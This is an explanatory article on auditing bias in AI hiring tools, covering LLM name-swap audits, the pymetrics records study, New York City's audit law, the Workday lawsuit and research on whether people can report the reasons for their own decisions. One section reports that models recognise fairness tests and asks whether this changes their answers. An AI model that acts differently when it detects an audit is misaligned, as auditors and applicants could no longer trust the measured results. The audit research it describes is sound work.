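Other design mistakes can make a model look biased when it isn't. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions to see whether wording mattered, and in one version Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower. But their schedule had put Black names on weaker applications. Under the original wording, these applications averaged 2.96 points, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01 points.

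### Why two careful studies can differ

Gao and colleagues found clear gaps in most of their models and Vohra and Ravikiran found none, but the two studies had only one model in common, Qwen3.5-397B. For that model, Gao and colleagues measured a gap of 1.04 points in favour of Black names. Its hiring ratings in Vohra and Ravikiran's study also slightly favoured Black names, but the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

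The number of borderline cases probably also matters, because a name can change a yes-or-no decision only if the application is near the cutoff. Gao and colleagues had thousands of job-candidate combinations, and many of them must have been close calls. Vohra and Ravikiran had 12 hiring profiles. If the models found most of those clearly good or clearly bad, changing the name would rarely change the decision, however precisely anyone measured it. Vohra and Ravikiran also pooled their five models for the main comparisons, while Gao and colleagues tested each model separately.

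The results are closer than the headlines suggest. Most of the gaps that Gao and colleagues found in later models are about one point or less, and the ratings in the second study lean in the same direction. Morla and colleagues, who wrote the profiles that Vohra and Ravikiran used, ran their own test on four models. White men's names scored lowest in every hiring result that remained significant after correction, by less than a third of the standard deviation between runs. Three of the four models came from one company, so this is modest support. Still, the evidence on names fits a slight tilt towards Black candidates in recent models better than a pro-white gap like GPT-3.5-turbo's. The tilt varies too much between models to assume it in an untested model.

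### What a null result leaves out

A null result on names rules out only a name effect above a certain size on the decisions tested, and real applications carry other signals. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The versions differed in names, titles, pronouns and descriptive wording. For example, a woman might be described as "understanding" and a man as "technical". Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions got a higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

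Much of the difference came from how the applicants were described. When both versions used the same descriptions, the man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

The result of an audit can depend as much on which decision the model makes as on the signal used. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini called women back more often than men, by 1.85 points. When Keita and colleagues had it act as an ordinary recruiter, it gave the male version of a résumé $899 more on average. The two tests used different signals, so they don't show why the results differ, but an employer who relied on the first result would not learn that the model can also favor men.

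Ranking models by a bias score is risky because the order can depend on which test is used. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten published or purpose-built tests of gender bias on the same ten models. Eight of the tests detected bias, but they agreed no better than chance on which models were more biased. The direction of the bias also depended on the test format. Models mostly favoured women when forced to choose between candidates, but tended to reproduce the usual stereotypes about men's and women's jobs when writing freely. The ranking comparison covered nine models, so it could have missed weak agreement between the tests, but it would have detected strong agreement.

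### Versions and prompts

Unlike a human recruiter, a model can be replaced overnight under the same name when its provider updates it. Across OpenAI's small models, the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of white names to 0.61 points in favour of Black names, and then to nothing detectable. Lukk used dated versions where providers offered them, which they do for only some models. Models that anyone can download are easier to retest, because an auditor can keep a copy and test it again years later. For a firm that rents its model, the records that Kleinberg and colleagues want would have to include the exact version, instructions and settings behind each decision, and even those don't allow a retest once the provider has withdrawn the model.

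The instructions and the job advertisement can also change the result. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small models and varied the advertisement instead of the candidate's qualifications. Scores for non-white candidates fell when the advertisement used phrases like "seamless cultural fit". The effect depended mainly on the application stating the candidate's race outright, which real applications seldom do. Realistic details about the company can also widen gaps.

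Measured bias can also depend on whether a model's reasoning is turned on. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned it on for two models, the advantage of Black names in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. This small exploratory test suggests a weakness in evidence from one-word answers. Roy and colleagues argue that an auditor should test the whole system as the employer has set it up, including its screening rules and answer format, because its judgments of applicants depend on more than which model it uses.

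### When the model recognises the test

Field experiments depend on employers not knowing that they are being tested. To find out whether models recognize such tests, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received earlier, in a new session, and asked what the request had been for. When the request contained four applications that were identical except for names associated with different races, the models described it in their own words as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They did so 2% of the time when the applications also differed in quality, and never when there was only one application.

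The models' answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. When a multiple-choice question listed a fairness test as an option, the models picked it for all of the obvious tests and 70% of the disguised ones. They also picked it for 74% of similar requests that contained no demographic comparison, so listing the option evidently led them to choose it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that a prompt that works well for measuring recognition in one model can do barely better than chance on another.

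It is less clear that recognizing an audit changes what a model decides. Lukk had models divide $10,000 among people asking for aid. The typical model always split the money equally when the requests differed only in names that signalled race, but almost never did when they also described different circumstances. The average racial gap rose from $36 in the first case to $121 in the second. Some of that rise may be noise, since Lukk averaged the size of the gaps regardless of direction and unequal splits leave more room for random differences. Lukk suggests that the models may have split the money equally because they detected an audit, but adds that an equal split may be the right answer when nothing else differs.

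Vohra and Ravikiran's results give some support to the simpler reading. Their models tied all four applicants every time the applications differed only in race, and every time they differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. But the models called the hobby comparisons bias tests as often as the race comparisons, so the experiment can't distinguish a response to being tested from a sensible response to otherwise identical applications.

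In both cases, putting identical applications side by side doesn't show how the model treats applications that differ. The audit by Gao and colleagues avoids this problem by giving the model one profile at a time, never alongside its matching profile. Auditors who need to test rankings can mix applications of different quality and rotate the names among them, so that names from each group appear equally often on strong and weak applications.

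## Auditing a deployed system from its records

Auditors can also use the decisions that a system has already made about real people. Unlike invented applications, these cases can't be affected by the model detecting a test, and they include every signal that applicants send, not only a name. But real applicants from different groups also differ in experience, skills and the jobs they want, so a gap in outcomes between groups isn't enough to establish its cause.

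### From outcomes to impact ratios

The auditor first decides which outcome to count. A screening program might recommend some applicants and the employer might interview some of those, and the gap between groups can differ at each stage. Next, the auditor sorts applicants into groups, ideally using the demographic information they reported, although many leave those questions blank. The auditor can then calculate each group's selection rate and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the highest group's rate.

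Under the four-fifths rule, a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, the usual term in US employment law for a substantially lower selection rate. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Investigators use it to decide where to look, but a low ratio doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law.

With few applicants, the ratio means little. If an employer selects 5 of 10 people from one group and 3 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.6, but a single different choice would have made the rates equal. Auditors therefore usually add a significance test, which divides the gap between the rates by its standard error:

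*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

*s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for the two groups combined. A *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

### How pooling can reverse a gap

Suppose an employer fills two jobs, and an auditor calculates the figures for each job and then for both together:

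| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio of the lower group | *z*, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | B: 0.75 | 2.7 |
| Job 2 | 80 of 400 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | B: 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Pooled | 140 of 500 (28%) | 194 of 500 (38.8%) | A: 0.72 | 3.6 |

Group B has a lower hiring rate than group A in both jobs, but a higher rate when the jobs are pooled, which makes the employer appear biased against group A. This happens because most of group B applied for job 1, where almost half of applicants are hired, while most of group A applied for job 2, where fewer than one in five are. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

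The figures for each job are the right ones to check whether the employer treats people who want the same job alike. The pooled gap could still matter if the employer had steered group A towards the harder job, for example by advertising job 1 mainly to group B.

Splitting the data by job makes each test weaker. Job 2 has the lower impact ratio, but its *z* of 1.4 could easily be due to chance. An auditor can recover some of the precision by comparing applicants within each job and then adding up the differences. If group membership made no difference, group B would get, on average, 192 of the 240 places in job 1 and 18.8 of the 94 places in job 2, or 210.8 in total. It got 194, a shortfall of about three standard deviations.

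### Four million applications to one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, uses the records of pymetrics, which screens job applicants for other firms. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Applicants to these employers play online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and Bommasani and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as recommendations. The models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and employers probably rejected most of those without anyone reading them.

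Earlier research by pymetrics staff had pooled all positions and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled, and a different one when they tested each position separately:

| Group | Selection rate, pooled | Impact ratio, pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |
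| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |

A position counted as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. The percentages are corrected for the large number of tests, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Without this correction, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6%.

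The flagged positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended these groups at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. These are net figures, and they don't show which applications those would have been.

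The disparities also varied by role. After the correction, 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 3.1% of sales positions. Even averaging within an occupation hid most of these disparities. The combined ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and that category had at most ten positions to test for either group.

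About 60% of applicants had no race on record, and the study left out positions where fewer than 30 people had reported theirs. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact as a result. The totals are probably too low, but the rates could be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from those who don't. The study also compares each group with whichever group did best in a position. Which group does best depends partly on chance, so some of the gaps are probably overstated.

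The study applies a US legal standard to applicants from around the world. Only 16% gave the United States as their country, and more than half gave no country. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they can't say whether the models detected real differences in suitability. The results are strong evidence of unequal outcomes in particular positions, but they don't show that the outcomes were unjustified.

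The models also tended to reject the same people. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with the field experiment on 108 large firms, where rejections looked independent. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the researchers designed the experiment's fictitious applicants to be about equally attractive. Real applicants differ, and sensible employers would tend to reject the same weak ones.

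Because the models always give the same gameplay the same score, pymetrics could also show how people would have fared if they had applied elsewhere. It ran 939 past applicants through 495 models. Every applicant would have been recommended by at least 52 models, even those who had been rejected by the models for every job they applied for.

### What an auditor inside the company could check

A few years earlier, pymetrics had passed an audit by outside researchers with unusual access. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company tested each model before a client used it. Staff ran the model on a separate set of past players, typically more than 10,000, with equal proportions from each protected group. They retrained any model whose impact ratio fell below 0.8 and abandoned it if they could not find a version that passed.

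The company ran this test at two cutoffs, the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores, because the same scores can pass at one cutoff and fail at another. Suppose the scores of groups A and B follow bell curves with the same spread, and group B's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. A cutoff that selects half of group A selects 42% of group B, for a ratio of 0.84. A cutoff that selects the top tenth of group A selects 6.9% of group B, and the ratio falls to 0.69.

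The auditors read the source code, analysed the data and considered how an employee might get round the test by mistake or on purpose. They concluded that pymetrics did what it claimed and had adequate safeguards. An outsider with only black-box access to a finished model could have measured its impact ratio on a set of test players, but could not have found out whether staff could release a model that failed the test.

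Bommasani and colleagues say that pymetrics funded the audit, and four of the audit paper's eight authors worked there. In the paper, Wilson and colleagues say that the company did not alter the methods or results.

The audit and the later study can both be right, because a model can pass its tests before release and still show adverse impact in use. Wilson and colleagues checked only the tests before release, although pymetrics said it also kept testing models on real applicants. The people who apply for a particular job are not a representative sample of past players. Black applicants for a finance job, for instance, may play the games differently from Black players in general, and white applicants may differ from white players in another way.

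### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access from two stronger kinds. White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. The auditor can try to interpret the model, retrain it, or search more effectively for inputs that make it fail. Outside-the-box access lets an auditor see how developers built and deployed the model, including their code, data, documents and internal tests.

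An auditor who can only send queries has to guess which ones to try, and this is the argument for stronger access. If a screening model marks down career breaks only for graduates of certain colleges, thousands of queries about names may never reveal the pattern. Training data or internal test results might show the auditor where to look. Wilson and colleagues relied mainly on this kind of material, which was easier to interpret because pymetrics used fairly simple models.

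*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, which lets them query the system. Queries produce evidence about the system itself, whereas documents describe what developers meant to build. Auditors can also run queries without understanding how the model works. Black-box access may still not be sufficient for an audit.

Auditors can't learn who applied, or what happened to those applicants, by querying a model or inspecting its weights. Bommasani and colleagues could find the gaps in individual positions only because pymetrics voluntarily gave them its records for a limited time. They worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing their records, and suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access.

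### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates, as DCI Consulting explains in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

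The law doesn't require audits to cover age or disability. It also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. It gives rejected applicants no right to an explanation of the result. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool plays a large enough part in decisions for the law to apply, so if an employer has published no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or believes it is exempt.

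Pooling data across employers is another weakness. The city's guidance lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues read its worked example as merging it all into one calculation. On the pymetrics records, that method would give Black applicants a reassuring ratio of 0.90.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. State auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's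 *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations.

Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but they deter nobody if the city doesn't find the violations. Complaints are a poor way to find them, because applicants often don't know that a program screened them or that the employer should have published an audit.

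### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. Mobley says employers using its software turned him down for more than 100 jobs, and alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. Four others over 40 joined the case. They say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were almost always rejected without an interview, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*.

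Workday doesn't employ the people who apply through its software, so the plaintiffs first needed a legal reason to hold it responsible. The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. It accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly handed it their usual task of rejecting and advancing candidates, as Akin explains in *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

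In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin let the age claim go ahead provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard at that stage as a "low bar". In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims under California law. In July she refused to let Workday appeal early against a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute, according to Law360's case page for *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

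More than 15,000 people have joined the collective action. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to split it into individual claims and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. The hearing is on March 9, 2027. No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

To have their claims tried together, members of the collective action must show that their situations are similar enough. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that courts examine this more strictly once both sides have exchanged evidence. Members must also show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. To win on disparate impact, the plaintiffs must then identify a specific practice and show that it caused worse outcomes for their group. Under the age statute, the defendant can still win by showing that the practice is based on a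 reasonable factor other than age.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the arguments in the company's court filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features processed the applications of most people in the collective action. The lawsuit concerns three features, which two companies built and trained on different data. Each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. Workday concludes that a court would have to examine its role job by job.

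That argument has some statistical merit, since pooling data from thousands of jobs can create a gap or hide one. But it also favours the vendor, because few rejected applicants could pay for a separate case about each job, and a single job may have too few applicants to distinguish a gap from chance.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation, and did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained in the case don't include it. If that's right, the plaintiffs can't yet calculate even a basic impact ratio for their main claim. The argument that algorithms make discrimination easier to prove depends on someone keeping the right records.

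Workday also points out that the plaintiffs described the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and nearly 500 that hadn't. This only slightly weakens their claim that the features caused the rejections. People who join a lawsuit over constant rejection will mostly report rejection everywhere, so the comparison would be unlikely to reveal an effect of the software even if there were one.

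### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, once filed a brief supporting Mobley, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which broadly rejected disparate impact liability, and both the EEOC and the Justice Department stopped bringing disparate impact claims.

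On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The department reasoned that the guidelines allow liability for unequal outcomes without regard to the employer's likely intent, which pressures employers to discriminate by race. Under the usual procedure, plaintiffs can still win after an employer justifies its policy if they show that a less discriminatory alternative exists (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*).

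The opinion would make each stage harder for plaintiffs. They would have to rule out other causes of the disparity. Employers would only have to show that a practice was reasonable or useful for a valid business purpose, and the department would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job. The plaintiffs' alternative would have to serve the employer equally well.

An impact ratio below 0.8 would therefore count for much less by itself, and access to the system would matter more. With the training data, an expert could build a second model and check whether it predicts performance equally well with a smaller gap in selection rates between groups. Bommasani and colleagues had 4 million applications but couldn't see how pymetrics developed its models, and they say they can't tell whether a less discriminatory version was available.

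The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It doesn't change the statute, and people can still bring their own suits against employers or use state law. The opinion also concerns Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers race and sex, while the collective action against Workday rests on a separate age discrimination statute.

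Some states are moving the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of its use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Mills reports that since October, Connecticut has barred employers from defending against a discrimination claim on the grounds that an AI system made the decision.

Federal agencies are withdrawing the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, removed references to them from its regulations on July 31, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The EEOC expects its rescission to take effect in January 2027, the National Law Review reports. Auditors can still calculate impact ratios, which New York City's law requires, but the federal government would no longer treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

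In December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring companies to report the race and sex of their workers (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex*). The commission had used these reports for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. They could help it choose which firms to investigate, but they couldn't replace the selection records that an audit needs, because they covered only the people a company employed and not those it turned away.

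## What people can report about their own decisions

When an employer has to explain why it rejected one applicant, it usually asks the person who made the decision. The answer is a self-report, a decision-maker's own statement of what influenced the decision. The common claim that people can examine their own biases depends on self-reports being accurate, at least when the person is honest and thinks carefully. Psychologists have tested whether self-reports are accurate by changing something that affects people's behaviour and then asking them what affected it.

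### Reasons that leave out the cause

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson reviewed many experiments and concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices.

In an experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, volunteers took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Some first took a dummy pill, which the experimenters said would cause a pounding heart, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach. Shocks cause the same symptoms, so the experimenters expected these volunteers to blame the pill for how they felt and tolerate stronger shocks. They took four times as much current as volunteers who had only the shocks to blame. When the experimenter asked why, a typical volunteer didn't really know, but suggested that building radios as a teenager might have got him used to shocks. Only 3 of 12 said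 they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. When the volunteers heard the theory, they typically said it probably applied to many people but not to them.

In another experiment, people with insomnia took a dummy pill at bedtime. Those who expected it to make them alert reported falling asleep 28% faster than on earlier nights, presumably because they blamed the pill for their restlessness and stopped worrying about it. Those who expected it to relax them took 42% longer. People in both groups attributed the change to other things, such as an exam that had gone well or trouble with a girlfriend, and almost all insisted that they had forgotten about the pill after taking it.

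An older experiment by Norman Maier shows most clearly where such explanations might come from. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they found it, they said things like "It just dawned on me." Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord.

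In a 1931 experiment, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at the same time. He set one cord swinging as a hint, and many people then solved the problem by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it. Some of them had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found useless. All of these people said the useless hint had helped them and the swinging cord had not. They evidently picked the cause that looked more relevant.

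Nisbett and Wilson argue that people generally explain their own decisions by inferring a plausible cause. A recruiter asked about a rejection considers what usually leads to rejections, finds that the applicant had little experience, and gives that as the reason. It may well be the right reason, but on this view the recruiter has inferred it, and a stranger with the same ideas about hiring could have done the same. If they are right, self-reports will be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it isn't.

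### Objections to the experiments

Some of this evidence was thin. Few researchers had published what their subjects said about their own reasoning, so Nisbett and Wilson relied partly on unpublished interviews and on what two colleagues told them about past experiments. They also wanted to know whether people who reported a bigger change in their feelings showed a bigger change in behaviour. Most researchers had not published that correlation, and Nisbett and Wilson inferred from this that it was not positive. Only three of the researchers they wrote to could still supply the figures, which were all close to zero.

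The questions also came after the event, when people may have forgotten something they had noticed at the time. In *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, Hurlburt (1990) treats the resulting dispute with Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who defended some kinds of verbal report, as typical of a polarised field. For an employer, it makes little practical difference whether a recruiter forgot the real reason for a decision or never knew it, since the recruiter can't report it in either case.

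A more serious problem is that most of these experiments compared groups. The pill raised the average shock that people accepted, but it may not have affected everyone who took it. One person may really have been used to shocks from building radios, just as some applicants rejected by a biased firm would have been rejected anyway. The group result shows that the explanations as a whole left out an important cause, but not whose explanation was wrong.

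The experimenters had also chosen influences that people were unlikely to suspect. This was a sensible way to test whether self-reports can fail, but it can't show how often they fail in ordinary decisions, where the real reason is often the obvious one.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues found a way to detect when an individual gives a false explanation. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), they present the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they say was famous but had no research programme following it up.

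In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

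People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Adding those who said later that they had noticed raises the figure to at most 26%. Even when they had unlimited time and the two faces looked quite different, people immediately noticed no more than 27% of swaps. The researchers call this choice blindness. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that later interviews confirmed that people weren't simply afraid to say that something odd was going on.

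After a swap, most people readily explained why they had chosen the face in front of them, although they had rejected it. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found these as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some were certainly false, because they cited a feature that only the rejected face had, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman gave dark hair as the reason. Others, such as praise for the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling, fitted the original choice better than the photograph in the person's hand, so some trace of the real reason had survived.

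The face experiments don't show that people also invent their reasons for ordinary choices. Someone fooled about which face they chose will naturally explain the wrong choice, and the failure may be in their memory of the choice rather than their knowledge of their reasons. Johansson and colleagues mention the broader conclusion only as a "radical reading". The stakes were also low, although *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that in later experiments many people still missed such changes when researchers took account of attention, engagement and social effects.

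The experiment shows that a confident, detailed explanation can be false. An employer who compares two recruiters' explanations can't tell from their fluency which explanation is right.

### Seeing bias in other people

People often make the same exception for themselves as the volunteers who thought the pill theory applied only to others. In surveys reported in *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002), people on average rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates in a seminar, or other travellers at an airport.

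If the members of a class rate themselves, on average, as less biased than their class, some of them must be wrong, though any one of them could be right. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves as better than average read a description of how bias could have affected that rating, and still insisted that the rating was accurate and objective. In another study, people explained their test results in ways that flattered them, and recognised this as bias when a peer did it but not when they did it themselves.

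Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, gives two main reasons why people see bias in others more readily than in themselves, besides the general wish to think well of oneself. First, people rely heavily on introspection to judge whether they are biased, although bias tends to work outside awareness. A recruiter who remembers no hostile thought about an applicant takes this as evidence of fairness, but a bias might have affected the decision without producing such a thought. Second, people believe that they see things as they are, so they assume that anyone who sees things differently must be biased.

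This casts doubt on the idea that people can find their own biases by looking inward, because a sincere search that finds nothing may only make them more confident that they are unbiased. But the surveys asked about biases in general and didn't compare how biased each person's decisions were with what that person believed.

### When the standard moves

An evaluator's stated reason for a hiring decision might be true and still hide a bias. Suppose a man and a woman apply to be chief of police, and one is tougher while the other communicates better. An evaluator who prefers to hire a man could decide that toughness matters more if the man is tougher, and that communication matters more if he communicates better. In either case, the evaluator could truthfully say that the man did better on the more important criterion.

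In 2005, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen reported experiments in which an applicant's sex didn't change how evaluators rated the applicant's qualities, but did change which qualities they considered important for a stereotypically male job, in favour of men. The evaluators who shifted their criteria most also saw themselves as more objective.

For this to happen sincerely, people must be able to change their standards without noticing. One experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe suggests they can. George Goethals and Richard Reckman put high school students in groups to discuss busing, the policy of transporting pupils between areas to racially integrate schools. In each group, a student working for the experimenters argued persistently against the view the others shared. Most of those who had supported busing changed sides. When asked to recall their original opinions, they remembered,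 on average, having been against it, even though they knew the experimenters had their original answers and would check.

The hiring result has not held up, though. In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, repeated the key parts of the experiments with a much larger sample and a plan registered in advance. Male evaluators favoured the female candidate overall, and female evaluators had no consistent preference. The candidate's sex had no overall effect on which criteria evaluators considered important. Evaluators who thought themselves highly objective did shift their criteria, but in favour of women.

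Of 194 researchers who forecast the results, 184 wrongly predicted that men would discriminate against the female candidate. Participants who had taken part in similar studies before tended to favour women, so Tierney and colleagues suggest that some participants, particularly men, recognised what the study was about and tried not to look sexist. Attitudes may also have changed since 2005. In any case, the original finding is no longer good evidence that evaluators generally change their criteria to favour men. An evaluator could still change a criterion to fit a candidate, and an honest report of the criterion would not reveal the change.

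### A hundred choices between two homes

The best evidence in favour of self-reports comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their five studies had 1,144 participants after exclusions. Of these, 723 made choices and then reported how they had made them, and the other 421 observed someone else's choices.

In two of the studies, each person made 100 choices, each between two imaginary rental homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. A third study used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

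The researchers worked out what each person had actually done by fitting models to the choices. In the fullest model, a person gives each home a value

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

where each *x* is the home's score on one attribute, usually from 0 to 1, and each *w* is the weight that the person puts on that attribute. Suppose someone puts a weight of 0.75 on size, 0.20 on the kitchen and nothing on the rest. A home that scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.375 + 0.04 = 0.415. One that scores 0.3 and 0.9 is worth 0.225 + 0.18 = 0.405, so the person should narrowly prefer the first. One choice reveals little about the weights, but a hundred choices narrow them down considerably.

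Only 40% of participants used this full method. The others simplified it by choosing on a single attribute, by treating all the attributes they cared about as equally important, or by noting which home was better on each attribute but not by how much. Some combined these shortcuts. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everybody used the full method, so they probably misjudged how well people knew their own methods.

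Morris and colleagues then calculated, for each person, the correlation between the nine weights the person reported and the nine that best fitted the person's choices. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of weights rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. The researchers also described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, whose predictions averaged only 0.44, and none predicted more than 0.80.

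About half the participants in the homes studies based their choices on a single attribute, so they could get a perfect correlation by naming it. Without these participants, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. The figure for films, where fewer people did this, was 0.52. People were worse at describing their method. Between 35% and 47% identified exactly which shortcuts they had used, whereas one in six would have done so by guessing.

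### What observers could work out

High accuracy doesn't prove that people observed their own thinking. They could have noticed that they kept picking large homes and inferred that size mattered to them, or assumed that they cared about the same things as everyone else, and someone watching them could have done the same.

To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each observer all of one participant's choices and asked the observer to report the weights and the method behind them. Only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy, which should have given them an advantage.

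| Choices | Average correlation, people who chose | Average correlation, observers |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.32 |

The observers did fairly well, so much of what people know about their own choices is available to anyone who can see those choices. But the people who made the choices did better, so they appear to have had privileged access, meaning information about their own processing that an observer of the same inputs and outputs lacks. This result contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's view that even accurate reports are only lucky inferences, and the evidence for it is better than theirs.

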